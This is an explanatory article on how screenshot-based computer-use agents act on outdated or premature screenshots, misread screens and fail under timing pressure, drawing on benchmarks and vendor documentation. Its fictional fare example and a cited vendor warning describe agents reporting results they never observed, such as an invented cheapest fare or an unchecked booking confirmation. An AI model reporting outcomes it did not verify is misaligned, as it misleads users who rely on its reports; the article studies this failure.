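# How screenshot-based computer-use agents act before a page loads and report results they never saw

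## How does a screenshot-based agent work?

A screenshot-based agent is an AI model that controls a computer by viewing images of the screen and issuing mouse and keyboard actions. It uses the same windows, buttons and web pages that people use, so it can operate software that has no API. Typical tasks include filling in forms, testing mobile apps and copying information between applications. The software around the model, called the harness, takes the screenshots, carries out the actions and sets how long to pause. A trajectory is the full record of one run, including the screenshots, the actions, the model's text and the final answer.

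*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 300 long tasks across desktop computers, phones and the web. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 68.5% success, compared with 77.3% for people. Agents often fail for simple reasons, such as acting before a page has finished loading or misreading a label, which the paper lists as separate types of failure. An agent can also end a run by reporting a result that was never on its screen.

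### The observe-and-act loop

A run starts with an instruction in ordinary language. From there the harness and the model take turns:

1. The harness captures the screen as a still image, shrinks it if necessary, and sends it to the model together with the instruction and some recent history.
2. The model reads the image and writes out an action, for example a left click at a point 512 pixels from the left edge and 742 from the top.
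3. The harness carries out the action. If it shrank the image, it first converts the model's coordinates back to the scale of the real screen. Developers who forget this conversion get clicks that are all consistently off target, according to Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026).
4. The harness pauses to let the interface respond, then captures the screen again.

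The loop ends when the run reaches its step limit or when the model replies with plain text instead of an action. That text is the report the user reads. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* sets out the basic version of the loop in a few lines of code, and no step in it compares the report with the screenshots.

The harness in Shen and colleagues' benchmark is fairly typical. At each step the model gets the instruction, the current screenshot and the three most recent steps with their images. It replies with a short reflection, which the harness only stores, and an action block, which the harness checks and executes. The harness then waits for the interface to settle, takes the next screenshot and adds everything to the trajectory. On Android the model can also reply with a WAIT command if the interface seems to need more time.

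*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) condenses the loop into two lines:

sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)

aₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | cₜ, yₜ), where yₜ = Screenshot(sₜ₊₁)

Here s is the state of the computer, a is an action, T is the computer's response to it, c is the context the model already holds, and π is the model's way of choosing an action. An action changes the state, the harness takes a screenshot of the new state, and the model picks its next action from the screenshot and the context. The notation omits the time this takes. A real computer can need many seconds to finish responding to a click, so the model sees the screen as it was when the pause ended, which may be before the new state is complete.

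The same paper compares this with agents that type commands. Each command returns an exit code, a number that shows whether it succeeded. A screenshot-based agent gets no such code, so the model has to work out from the picture whether its click did anything.

Messages from the harness can seem to confirm that an action worked when they don't. In Anthropic's tool, only two of the 17 available operations, screenshot and zoom, return an image. After a click, the harness can return just "OK", which means that it sent the click. In the interface that OpenAI documents, a requested action has the status "completed" as soon as the model finishes writing the request, before any click has happened. Models may also send several actions at once, such as clicking a search box, typing a query and taking a screenshot. The harness runs them in order and stops if one fails. Clicking the wrong thing doesn't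 count as a failure, because the harness still carried out the click as requested. It then types the query into whatever has keyboard focus.

In any harness, the model sees only separate still images and nothing that happens between them. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) points out that each screenshot shows the interface at the time of capture, without the history that led to it. If the harness takes one screenshot at 1 second and the next at 7, an error message that appears at 2 seconds and vanishes at 5 is missing from the trajectory. The gap between screenshots includes the pause after the action and the time the model spends computing, and the computer keeps running during both.

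Older screenshots can also be dropped from the model's input. Each screenshot uses roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the units of text and image data that a model processes. For most of its models, Anthropic suggests keeping the last three screenshots and clearing older ones every 25 turns. An agent that writes its report after a long run may therefore be relying on its own notes about screenshots that are no longer in its input.

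### Why an open page may not hold the answer

When someone clicks a link, the browser sends a request to a server, which first sends back an HTML file, the text of the page with markup around it. MDN's *Populating the page*, a reference article for web developers, describes how the browser turns this file into a visible page. The browser starts with the first chunk of data, usually about 14 kilobytes, without waiting for the rest. It turns the markup into a tree of elements, works out where each element goes, and paints them. Images and scripts come later, because the browser requests them only when it reaches their links in the markup. If a late image has no declared size, the browser recomputes the layout, and things already on the screen move. Even a fully painted page may not respond to clicks yet, since a large script can keep the browser busy for a second or more.

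Many modern sites send even less at first. The first response contains a header, menus and empty boxes. JavaScript, code that runs in the browser, then fetches the data and builds the rest. *Client-side rendering of HTML and interactivity*, on Google's developer site web.dev, warns that building a lot of a page this way can block the browser while the code runs. In the meantime, the visitor usually sees a spinner or grey placeholder shapes. Cookie notices, advertisements and promotional banners load separately and can push everything below them down the page. This order is deliberate. MDN's *Web performance* recommends making a site usable as early as possible while the remaining parts load in the background.

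A page can therefore open before the answer is on the screen, and the browser's own signals are a poor guide to when the answer arrives. web.dev's *Largest Contentful Paint (LCP)* (2019) explains that older signals, such as the "load" event, do not necessarily match what the user sees. A newer signal, First Contentful Paint, marks the first content of any kind, which may be only a loading indicator. Largest Contentful Paint marks when the largest image, text block or video in view appears, and Google wants sites to reach it within 2.5 seconds on at least three quarters of page loads.

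An agent still can't rely on this event to know that a page is ready. In web.dev's Instagram example, the largest element is the logo, which loads early and stays the largest while other content is still loading. The measure also starts when the user navigates to the page, so it does not time the response to a Search button pressed later on that page.

*WaitLens* (Ikeura, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that test mobile apps, uses a definition that fits an agent better. A screen is ready when it shows the main response to the last action, with enough information for the next decision. In their example from a music app, a playlist's header is visible 1.25 seconds after the tap, but the songs don't appear until 1.50 seconds. The image from 1.25 seconds could easily pass for a finished page, which is why Ikeura and colleagues argue that a single screenshot may not reveal whether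 the screen is ready.

Content that loads late also moves what is already on the page. web.dev's *Cumulative Layout Shift (CLS)* gives the example of an alphabetical list of animals that gains new entries as more results arrive. "Cat" stays at the top, while "Zebra" moves down by about 30% of the height of the visible page. If the visible page is 720 pixels high, that is about 216 pixels, several times the height of an ordinary button. People also misclick when a page shifts. In another web.dev example, a user confirms a large order that they meant to cancel.

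### Pixels, the DOM and the accessibility tree

A model can be given a web page as a screenshot, a DOM (Document Object Model) or an accessibility tree. The DOM is the browser's internal tree of everything on the page. The accessibility tree is a leaner version that browsers build for screen readers and similar aids, with a role and a label for each element. *TimeWarp* (2026) shows one old Wikipedia page in all three forms. In the HTML, a link to the home page sits inside tags and attributes. In the accessibility tree, the same link is an entry with the role "link", the label "Home" and a note that it is clickable and visible. The screenshot shows the page as a visitor would see it.

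Text has advantages over screenshots. A button below the visible part of the page can already be in the DOM or the accessibility tree, as *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) notes, while an agent that relies on screenshots may have to scroll and look again. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* lets the model use either screenshots or the tree, and with the tree it can click on a reference such as "ref_3" instead of a pixel position. The reference still points to the same button if the layout shifts, and if the button is gone, the harness can return an error saying that the reference is stale. A click on a pixel position triggers no such error, because it lands on whatever is there.

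The main argument for screenshots is coverage. Raw DOM text quickly becomes too long to be practical, according to *Building Browser Agents* (2025), and accessibility trees have gaps on the many sites whose developers never did the extra work they require. Shen and colleagues chose screenshots for their main experiments because every platform can supply them. Embedded video, remote desktops and interfaces that a program draws on a canvas often have no useful entry in the accessibility tree. Screenshots can also miss things. Anthropic describes dropdown menus that open outside the part of the screen the harness captures, so the model cannot see them.

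Using text doesn't remove the timing problem either, because an accessibility tree read at 1 second lists only what exists at 1 second. Text can still help the harness check the model's actions. The model in one of OpenAI's sample programs sees only screenshots, but just before each click the harness looks up where the target is now and blocks the click if the target has moved away.

### An invented example: the cheapest fare

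The following run is fictional, including its times and prices. A user asks an agent to find the cheapest flight from Lisbon to Oslo on a particular day. The agent has filled in the search form.

| Time | On the screen | What happens | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The completed form | The agent clicks Search | None |
| 1 s | A Sort button, three fares (€212, €189, €240) and a spinner | The harness takes a screenshot, and the model starts work on it | Premature observation |
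| 4 s | The full results and a banner, which pushes the Sort button down | The model is still working from the image taken at 1 s | None yet |
| 6 s | A "Nearby airports" checkbox where the Sort button used to be | The click meant for Sort ticks the checkbox | Stale decision |
| 8 s | A long list under the heading "Recommended" | The harness takes a new screenshot, and the model takes the list to be in order of price | Misreading |
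| 12 s | The same list | The agent reports a cheapest fare of €149, which no screenshot shows | Fabrication |

A premature observation is a screenshot taken after an action but before the screen is ready. This one did not have to cause any harm, because the screenshot showed the spinner and the model could have chosen to wait.

The click at 6 seconds is a stale decision, meaning an action chosen from a screenshot that no longer matches the screen when the action arrives. The model clicked exactly where the Sort button had been until two seconds earlier. The term covers two situations, which Chen and Wang distinguish. In one, newer evidence is available before the agent commits to its action, but the agent still acts on the old screenshot. In the other, the screen changes after the agent has committed and can no longer revise the action.

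By 8 seconds the screenshot is up to date and shows the heading "Recommended", but the model still misreads it, which means it takes the image to show something it does not. An agent that treats the top fare as the cheapest has no reason to scroll down.

The €149 is a fabrication, a claim in the agent's report that has no evidence in the trajectory. The number is in neither the partial list nor the full one. If the agent had named €189 as the cheapest fare while a screenshot showed one for €175, the error would have been a contradiction, which is a separate category.

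The example combines these failures deliberately, so it isn't evidence that looking early leads an agent to make up a fare. Each failure can occur without the others. An agent that looks too early can still click correctly if the button it needs is already in its final place. A decision can also become outdated even if the screenshot was accurate when it was taken. Chen and Wang built a test in which the agent has to click a moving balloon. In the run they illustrate, the agent picked the right spot in its screenshot but missed by 84 pixels because the balloon moved while the model was computing. Misreading can happen even when nothing on the page is moving, as with forms and calendars, where Shen and colleagues find it especially visible.

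An agent can fabricate a result even when every screenshot was taken at the right time and the model read each one correctly. Anthropic warns developers that Claude "sometimes assumes outcomes of its actions without explicitly checking their results". An agent that does this could click Book for the right fare on a fully loaded page, then tell the user the booking is confirmed without looking at the next screen.

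## Why do agents act before the screen is up to date?

An agent can act on an outdated screenshot for two reasons. The harness may take the screenshot before the application has finished responding to the last action. Or the screenshot may be accurate when the harness takes it, but the screen changes while the model is computing its next action. Both happened in the fare example. The harness took a screenshot too early, one second after the click on Search, and a banner moved the Sort button while the model was computing.

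In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) count an action as stale only if it was right for the screenshot and a later change on the screen made it wrong. A click that was already wrong for the screenshot is the model's mistake.

A longer pause after each action makes it less likely that the agent takes a screenshot before the page has loaded. But the screen can still change after the screenshot, while the model is producing its response, and a longer pause doesn't shorten that time.

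### When the screenshot comes too soon

Most harnesses partly avoid taking screenshots too early because they are slow. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how fast agents work, reports that a typical harness needs two to three seconds to carry out an action and return the next screenshot. The delay comes from executing the action, waiting for the application and sending data over the network, and it happens to give the application time to open a menu or a dialog.

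Aggarwal and colleagues then built a much faster link between the model and the desktop, which returns a screenshot 2 to 28 milliseconds after an action. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra opened a Save As dialog, but the next screenshot didn't show it. The model took no other action before requesting a second screenshot 5.8 seconds later, and this one showed the dialog. This is a clear case of premature observation, though a single run can't show how common the problem is.

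The faster link did not reliably save time either. GPT-6 Astra waited more often and took more turns, which could cancel out the time saved. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute this to developers not having trained these models on desktops with different response speeds.

Developers usually set the pause by hand. Su and colleagues found pauses from 0 to 10 seconds in the official agent scripts for OSWorld, a widely used benchmark of desktop tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a successor with longer tasks, uses a 3-second pause after every action. A menu will normally have opened by then, but a page that needs data from a slow server may not be ready.

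### Several actions from one screenshot

When a model sends several actions at once, it has to choose the later ones before it gets a screenshot showing what the first one did. Anthropic's demo code has a tool for sending actions this way, computer_batch, so that a click, some typing and a key press need one round trip to the model instead of three.

Suppose the agent in the fare example had sent three clicks together: open the Sort menu, choose the lowest price, select the top fare. Because the banner had moved the Sort button, the first click would have ticked the checkbox instead of opening the menu, and the other two would have landed on whatever was in those places. Anthropic warns developers about this kind of compounding error. It recommends batching actions that don't depend on each other's visible results, such as filling in several fields of a form, and advises against batching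 when the agent is exploring or recovering from a mistake.

How often an agent gets a new screenshot can depend on which model it uses. In the *OSWorld 2.0* experiments, GPT-5.5 always sent its actions in batches. The Claude models did so only when the experimenters enabled a batch tool.

### Screenshots from a cache

Sometimes the harness requests a screenshot at the right time and gets an old one. A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, reported such a bug on Cursor's user forum. The agent has one tool that returns a text description of a web page and another that returns an image. The user built a test page that switched between a five-item list and a six-item list every three seconds, and called both tools repeatedly over about 12 minutes. In two of the pairs of results, the text described one list and the image showed the other.

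These results alone are weak evidence of a caching bug, because the page could have switched between the two calls. The user also points out that five images in a row were identical to the last byte, but a page with only two states should produce identical images whenever it is in the same state. Cursor's staff provided stronger evidence when they confirmed the bug in a reply. They expected to fix it by forcing the browser to draw a fresh image before each capture, and advised users to check a page's state with the text tool in the meantime.

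An agent that relies only on screenshots has no such second source. Waiting longer may not help either, because the harness could return the same outdated screenshot file after the pause.

### Why the model takes so long

In most systems that researchers have timed, the model's computation takes up more of each step than the pause does. In an early study, *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) timed Agent S2, then a leading open-source agent, on 37 OSWorld tasks. Model calls to plan the next step and to reflect on whether the last one had worked took between 75% and 94% of the total time, depending on the application. Taking screenshots took less than 4%, and carrying out the actions took less than 3%. In one of their examples, an agent needed 12 minutes to change the line spacing of two paragraphs, which they estimate should take a person under 30 seconds.

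Steps also became slower as a run went on, because the harness sent the model the history of all previous steps each time and the prompt kept growing. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones, which gave the screen more time to change during each one. Clearing old screenshots, as Anthropic recommends, limits the prompt's growth.

Abhyankar and colleagues also tried adding an accessibility tree, a text description of the screen, to the screenshots. Generating the tree took 3 to 26 seconds, depending on the application. A tree that takes 26 seconds may be out of date before the model receives it.

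Agents have become much faster since then. With GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, Aggarwal and colleagues measured an average of about 90 seconds for an entire OSWorld task. A single step still takes seconds, though:

- On a Galaxy S26 Ultra phone, *PastForward* (2026) measured a median of 8.34 seconds for the model to produce an action. The median time from the action to the next screenshot was 2.01 seconds. In the slowest tenth of cases, the two stages took more than 10.45 and 5.20 seconds.
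- Su and colleagues cite an average gap of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and action on OSWorld, and gaps of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds on Android.
- Li and Shi (2026), in *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use*, put the usual interval between screenshots at 3 to 5 seconds. Their slowest model, Grok-4, needed 80 to 180 seconds for each call.

Much of this time goes into writing text that the computer never uses. Chen and Wang timed Agent S3, a newer version of Agent S2, and found that it spent 51.9% of its response time writing prose to check the last step, describe the screenshot and plan the next move. Another 16.2% went to a second model that locates the target on the screen. Chen and Wang's own controller, Chronotope, skips most of this and has the model write little more than the action. With the same 27-billion-parameter model, it cut the response time by 85.5%.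 The model took slightly longer per token, so the saving came from writing much less text.

Cutting the model's reasoning doesn't always speed up the task, however. When Aggarwal and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 3 Flash Preview from low to medium, the average task time fell from 492 to 268 seconds and the score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%. At low effort the model repeated actions that didn't work, such as entering spreadsheet text through key combinations, so it needed 56 steps on average instead of about 33. Each step took eight to nine seconds on average at both settings, so the screen had about as much time to change during each step at low effort as at medium.

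### Four events and four failures

Response time alone doesn't explain why an action failed, since the same delay can do harm in different ways. Chen and Wang therefore divide each step into four events:

1. **Environment change:** something that matters to the task changes on the screen.
2. **Observation:** a screenshot becomes available to the agent.
3. **Decision:** the agent commits to an action and can no longer change it.
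4. **Action receipt:** the application receives the click or keystroke.

The order of these events determines the type of failure:

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | Evidence disappears before the agent observes it | An error message comes and goes between two screenshots |
| Stale | Newer evidence is available before the decision, but the agent uses an older screenshot | A button has already moved, and the agent clicks its old position |
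| Invalidated | The action is right at the time of the decision, but the screen changes before the application receives it | A button moves just before the click lands |
| Late | The action arrives after the opportunity has closed | A dialog has already dismissed itself |

In two of their test runs, the agent tried to click a notification, but the click arrived 400 milliseconds after the screenshot and the notification was gone. In the first run, it vanished after the agent decided to click, while the click was on its way. In the second, it vanished before the decision, but the latest screenshot still showed it. The order matters because delivering the click faster could have helped in the first run, but in the second the agent needed a newer screenshot.

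Chen and Wang use "stale" more narrowly than Su and colleagues, whose term also covers invalidated actions. Ordinary harnesses make the distinction even less clear. In the fare example, newer evidence existed because the banner was on the screen for two seconds before the click, but it never reached the agent because these harnesses take no screenshots while the model is computing.

In this model, a premature observation is one made before an important change in the environment, such as the arrival of the full search results. It isn't one of the four failures, but it can lead to a stale or invalidated action because the rest of the page is still loading.

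### Experiments with a paused and a moving screen

To test these failures, Chen and Wang built ChronotopeGym, a set of five small tasks in which the screen changes while the agent is working:

- **Disappearing Notification:** click a button before it vanishes.
- **Moving Balloon:** click a balloon that drifts or jumps.
- **Expiring Authenticator Code:** type a four-digit code that may change.
- **Displaced Button:** click a Continue button that a banner may push down the page.
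- **Reversing Trading Signal:** buy, sell or wait according to a signal that may reverse.

Each experiment ran 100 randomly seeded variations of the same task under up to three conditions. In Paused, the task stops until the agent responds. In Live, the task keeps going, and the action has to be right when the application receives it. In Replay, the agent receives the same changing screenshots at the same times as in Live, but an action that was right for the first screenshot still counts. If an agent does well in Replay and badly in Live, it failed because its action was no longer valid when it arrived, not because the changing images confused it.

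In the notification task, the notification disappeared after 4 seconds, but an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B took 5.3 seconds to respond. The agent succeeded in every Paused and Replay trial and failed in every Live trial, although it had identified the right button. Another agent, which uses one model to plan and a second to find the target, succeeded in 96% of Replay trials and 29% of Live trials.

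Agents also failed when they met the deadline. In the balloon and trading tasks, the success rate fell from 100% in Paused and Replay to 0% in Live. The agent clicked where the balloon had been or followed a trading signal that had since reversed.

Chen and Wang then isolated the effect of an old screenshot. They kept the model call, decision time and click arrival time the same, and changed only which screenshot supplied the click position. With the balloon moving at 4 to 16 pixels per second, clicks based on the first screenshot always missed, while those based on the latest screenshot before the decision always hit. This is strong evidence that an old screenshot can cause a failure by itself.

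### Keep, restart or update?

If the screen changes while the model is computing, the agent can keep its original action, run the model again on a newer screenshot, or update only the outdated part of the action. Chen and Wang compared these three options. The table gives successes out of 100 trials with Qwen3.8-27B.

| What changes | Keep | Restart | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 1 pixel per second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
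| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Named balloon moves among others at 8 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 99 |
| Balloon jumps 96 pixels once, at 2 seconds | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Code changes once, at 2 seconds | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Banner moves the button once, at 2 seconds | 0 | Not reported | 100 |

When the balloon moved at 2 pixels per second, the original click would have hit it every time, but restarting required a second model call, which added so much delay that every trial failed. Restarting more than doubled the response time, adding as much as 6.1 seconds, while updating the click position took about a thousandth of a second.

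The results are very different when the screen changes once and then stays still. Restarting succeeded in 99 trials with the jumping balloon and 98 with the changing code. A loading page usually settles, so it is closer to these cases than to a balloon that never stops. Taking a new screenshot and running the model again may therefore be good enough for a page that is merely slow, even though it takes several seconds.

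The tests that favour restarting involve only one change, but a real page can change several times as images, results and banners load. The task most like a web page, with the banner and the button, has no reported result for restarting. In the balloon tests, the restart began only once the target had moved by 6 pixels, but on an ordinary page the harness would first have to work out which of many changes matter.

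The updates in the last column are specific to each task. One tracks a balloon and another reads a new code, and neither would work on an arbitrary website. Chen and Wang acknowledge this limit and note that a more general model for the job would add cost and delay. Updating a position or a number also can't help when the action itself has become wrong. If the trading signal reverses from buy to sell, for example, the model has to decide again. Results also varied by model. With the smaller UI-TARS-1.5-7B, updating succeeded in 69 of 100 balloon trials at 8 pixels per second.

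All five tasks are synthetic, and each centers on a change that the experimenters chose and timed. Chen and Wang also tested an agent's timing only after it had passed a check with the screen paused. That makes it easier to attribute failures to timing, but the success rates are weak evidence of how often such failures occur in everyday work. The models ran on a single local GPU and produced about 12 tokens per second, so a faster system would fail at different speeds and deadlines.

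Speed matters even with updates. With 16 seconds to respond, Chronotope succeeded in every trial and Agent S3 in 88%. With 8 seconds, Chronotope still succeeded in every trial, but Agent S3 succeeded in none. With 1 second, both failed.

### When the right action comes too late

An agent might miss a deadline because it was unprepared or because it generated its answer too slowly. Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?*, distinguished between these explanations with a simple test. A prompt appears on screen for a fraction of a second, naming one of three keys to press. The agent knows beforehand that a prompt will come, but not which key it will name.

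The ordinary agent waits for the prompt, takes a screenshot and generates an action, which takes about 567 milliseconds. In the alternative version, the same model writes a short plan before the prompt appears, with one branch for each possible key. When the screen changes, it only has to name the matching branch, and the harness presses the key.

With 650 milliseconds to respond, preparation raised the number of successful trials from 21 to 33 out of 42. With 500 milliseconds, the number rose from 0 to 28. Another version that predicted two steps ahead but still had to generate its action after the prompt appeared failed every time. These results suggest that slow generation at the moment of decision was the main problem.

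The advantage is narrow, however. It appeared in two models with similar architectures, and slower models did worse with preparation than without it. On 39 deadline tasks from another benchmark, the prepared agent succeeded on 6 and the ordinary agent on 7. The prepared agent did better when it could list all the possible responses in advance, but worse when a task needed several steps or when an important value or position appeared only late.

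Few loading pages require action this quickly. A slow click can still work if the page has finished loading and stays open. Delays matter more when the agent has only a short time to respond, such as when a dialog closes itself or a login request expires.

### What agents miss between screenshots

Responding faster doesn't help an agent if the evidence it needs was never in a screenshot. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments*, give the example of a website that briefly displays a cache error and tells the user to click Refresh. The message disappears before the next screenshot, so the agent sees an ordinary login page and keeps clicking Login.

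Their benchmark, DynamicGUIBench, has 149 desktop tasks with changes of this kind. The best existing agent they tested, based on Qwen3-VL-8B, completed 15.1% of the tasks. Their own agent, which uses the same model but receives selected frames from a recording of the screen, completed 22.1%.

The extra frames accounted for only part of that gain, raising the score from 15.1% to 17.4%, a difference of three or four tasks. Most of the rest came from a second model, GPT-5.4-mini, which reviewed the agent's progress. When Liu and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B as the reviewer instead, the score fell to 11.3%, below the original agent's.

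Li and Shi ran a larger comparison on DynaCU-Bench, a set of 100 browser tasks that involve movement, sound or both. One task asks how many customer reviews contain the word "excellent", but the page shows five reviews one at a time in rotation. Their system captures changed frames between the usual screenshots, transcribes speech and has the model write down what it sees. It raised the number of completed tasks from 38 to 82 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 37 to 57 for GPT-5.4.

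Those gains also have several causes. Many of the tasks depend on speech, which screenshots can't capture. For Claude, 19 of the 44 extra points came from a better-organised prompt, which included a list of the page's interactive elements. The additional frames added 1 point by themselves, but they added 10 once the model also described them in words. On Gemini 3 Flash, the additional frames lowered the score by 12 points because they made the model worse at choosing where to click.

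More frequent screenshots can capture evidence that an agent would otherwise miss, but the model may not use them well. Processing them also takes time. In the browser games, agents tended to do worse with Li and Shi's system than with ordinary screenshots, because the extra processing made slow agents even slower.

### Which benchmarks let the screen move?

A benchmark can hide timing failures if nothing important changes while the model is computing. Researchers describe the standard benchmarks differently. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *Benchmarking Living-Screen-Native GUI Agents on Short-Video Platforms* that conventional benchmarks treat the world as frozen between actions. In their survey, Chen and Wang classify OSWorld, WebArena and AndroidWorld as benchmarks where the software keeps running.

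In OSWorld, the desktop keeps running while the model computes, so a page can finish loading or a notification can appear. But the benchmark doesn't penalise an action for arriving late, and a document or settings window usually looks the same ten seconds later. Mind2Web and ScreenSpot are static because they use recorded pages or still images.

| Benchmark | The screen while the model computes | Does the score depend on when the action arrives? |
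|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web, ScreenSpot | Frozen | No |
| OSWorld, WebArena, AndroidWorld | Keeps running | No |
| DynamicGUIBench | Changes according to a script | No |
| LivingScreen (Yao and colleagues) | Videos keep playing | No |
| DynaCU-Bench | Keeps running, with timers | Yes |
| Dong and colleagues' key test | Prompt expires | Yes |
| ChronotopeGym | Paused or moving, by choice | Yes, in Live |

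A model can thus score high on OSWorld and still time its actions poorly. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash both reach 91.6% on the OSWorld tasks that Aggarwal and colleagues selected, but that score doesn't measure how often either model would click in the wrong place if the target moved.

LivingScreen tests a different skill with 499 tasks on a copy of a short-video app, where the agent can take a screenshot or record the screen for several seconds. People completed 94.0% of the tasks, and the best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, completed 69.3%. Yao and colleagues attribute many failures to models watching far more or far less than a task requires. The gap between people and models also reflects ordinary difficulty understanding videos, so it doesn't measure timing alone.

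*Realtime-Bench* (2026), one of two newer benchmarks that control time more directly, can run the same environment with three different clocks. With Paused Clock, no time passes while the model computes. With Wall Clock, the environment advances by the model's actual response time. Token Clock advances it according to the amount of text the model generates, so faster hardware alone gives a model no advantage. None of the three counts the time needed to carry out a click, so the benchmark is better suited to studying changes during the model's computation than screenshots taken too soon after a click.

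*The World Won't Wait* (2026) uses six types of game that keep running while the model responds, with the agent's previous command still in effect. It separates response latency, the time from an observation to the model's reply, from action age, the time from the observation until the action takes effect. The two differ when a finished reply has to wait before the game can apply it. The same distinction applies when a model sends a batch of desktop clicks all at once, because the screenshot they are based on is older when the last click runs than when the first one does.

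## Why do models misread what is on the screen?

An agent can misread a screenshot even when the harness took it at the right moment. After each action, the model has to infer from the new image whether anything changed, whether its action caused the change, and whether the change was the intended one.

*Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes an easy case in which an agent clicks "By date" in Chrome's browsing history and five parts of the screen change. The mouse pointer moves away, the web address changes, the selected view switches from "By group" to "By date", a message in the middle of the page changes, and the taskbar clock moves forward. The clock has nothing to do with the click, and the pointer shows only that the mouse moved, but the other three changes show that the click worked. Telling whether an action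 worked is harder when the only sign of success is a text cursor beside a different letter, or when choosing another year redraws much of the page.

Misreading the screen is a different failure from clicking in the wrong place. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how agents fail, counts an error as a missed click only if the model's reasoning identified the right target. If the reasoning identified the wrong target, the model either misread the screen or misunderstood the task.

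### When one image fits two explanations

Some screenshots don't contain enough information to answer the three questions. In Ikeura and colleagues' music app, a screenshot taken before the songs appear could equally show an empty playlist. Similarly, a flight search that is still loading can look like one that found nothing, and an agent that confuses the two may tell the user there are no flights.

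A second screenshot helps only if the screen has changed since the first. Pages can pause while they load, so a still screen may not be finished. When Su and colleagues trained a small model to recognise finished screens, they used what happened next in each recording to determine the correct answer. They found that general-purpose models read a static screen reliably but are weak at judging whether it will stay static. The untrained model that Ikeura and colleagues tested judged readiness correctly in only 54% of cases.

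An agent can also mistake old results for new ones. Suppose the agent in the fare example changes the travel date and clicks Search again. Until the new fares arrive, the page may keep showing the old ones in the same layout, with no sign in the list that they are out of date.

Other changes never appear on the screen at all. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026), in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, write the state of a desktop as

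s = (v, h, p, r, c)

where v is what is visible, h is hidden application state such as the clipboard, p is the saved files, r is the state of running programs and c is the context of the task. A screenshot is o = R(s), where R stands for drawing the screen. Two different states can produce almost the same image. A saved document and an unsaved one, for example, may differ by a single character in the title bar.

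An unchanged screen doesn't prove that an action failed. *OSExpert* (2026), which has agents learn software by exploring it, gives the example of clicking a button that opens a sidebar. If the sidebar is already open, the click is reasonable but nothing happens.

Agents can also make the reverse mistake and treat an unrelated change as progress. If a notification appears just after an agent clicks Save, the screen has changed, but the file may not have been saved. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), which compares agents that use screens with agents that type commands, finds that screen-based agents often rely on visible feedback and stop without checking that the saved result exists.

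### Desktop-Delta Bench

Pillai and colleagues tested how well models understand changes on a desktop. People did office tasks on a Linux computer, using about 15 applications, while a program captured the screen ten times a second and logged every click and keystroke. The researchers turned these recordings into 2,013 questions of two kinds, and a second person reviewed each question.

In the 463 ordering questions, the model sees three shuffled screenshots, labelled A, B and C, and has to put them in chronological order. The screenshots are seconds or minutes apart, with many actions in between. In 105 questions, one screenshot is a decoy from a different recording, which the model has to exclude. The model is told that there may be a decoy, but not whether there is one. Random guessing would be right 8.3% of the time.

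In the 1,550 action questions, the model sees the screen just before and just after one action. It has to name the type of action (click, drag, scroll, typing or key command) and give the details, such as where the click landed or what the person typed.

The researchers tested eight models in July 2026, each at two reasoning settings, and ran the ordering questions with and without a description of the task. The table gives each model's best score in any setting. The last column is an F1 score, which penalises both missed actions and wrong labels, averaged over the five types of action. A perfect score is 1, and a model that always answered "click" would get 0.17.

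| Model | Ordering fully correct | Decoys identified | Type of action (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.1% | 96.2% | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61.1% | 92.4% | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.4% | 97.1% | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 54.3% | 0.75 |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.1% | 91.4% | 0.63 |
| GLM-4.6V | 31.7% | 81.9% | 0.48 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.5% | 29.5% | 0.56 |
| Holo 3.1 | 27.0% | 21.9% | 0.54 |

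About two thirds is therefore the best model's accuracy on one kind of question. Without the task description, the four proprietary models averaged 53.5% on ordering and the four open ones 30.6%. Even these scores may overstate the models' accuracy, because the researchers allowed up to three retries per question and kept the best result.

Models were much better at telling which screenshots belonged together than at telling which came first. In its best setting, Claude Opus 4.8 identified 97.1% of the decoys, which left only two screenshots to put in order. It got the whole answer right in 51.4% of cases, so when it found the decoy, it ordered the other two correctly about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Gemini 3.6 Flash did so about 69% of the time in its best setting for these questions. Describing the task raised the share of decoys that models found by 6.9 percentage points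 on average, but slightly lowered their scores on questions without a decoy.

Some models also tended to list the images in the order they received them. When GLM-4.6V and MiniMax M3 got an ordering question wrong, they answered A, B, C in 38% to 46% of cases, and C, B, A in less than 6%. The labels were balanced so that this habit would not raise a model's score. A model with the same habit could assume that the last image in its input is the latest state of the screen, whatever the image shows. That assumption is usually correct in an ordinary agent run, so the problem would stay hidden until the harness supplied an old screenshot.

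Tasks were especially difficult when their instructions changed partway through, such as when someone cancelled a meeting late. No model averaged more than 47.7% on ordering questions from these recordings.

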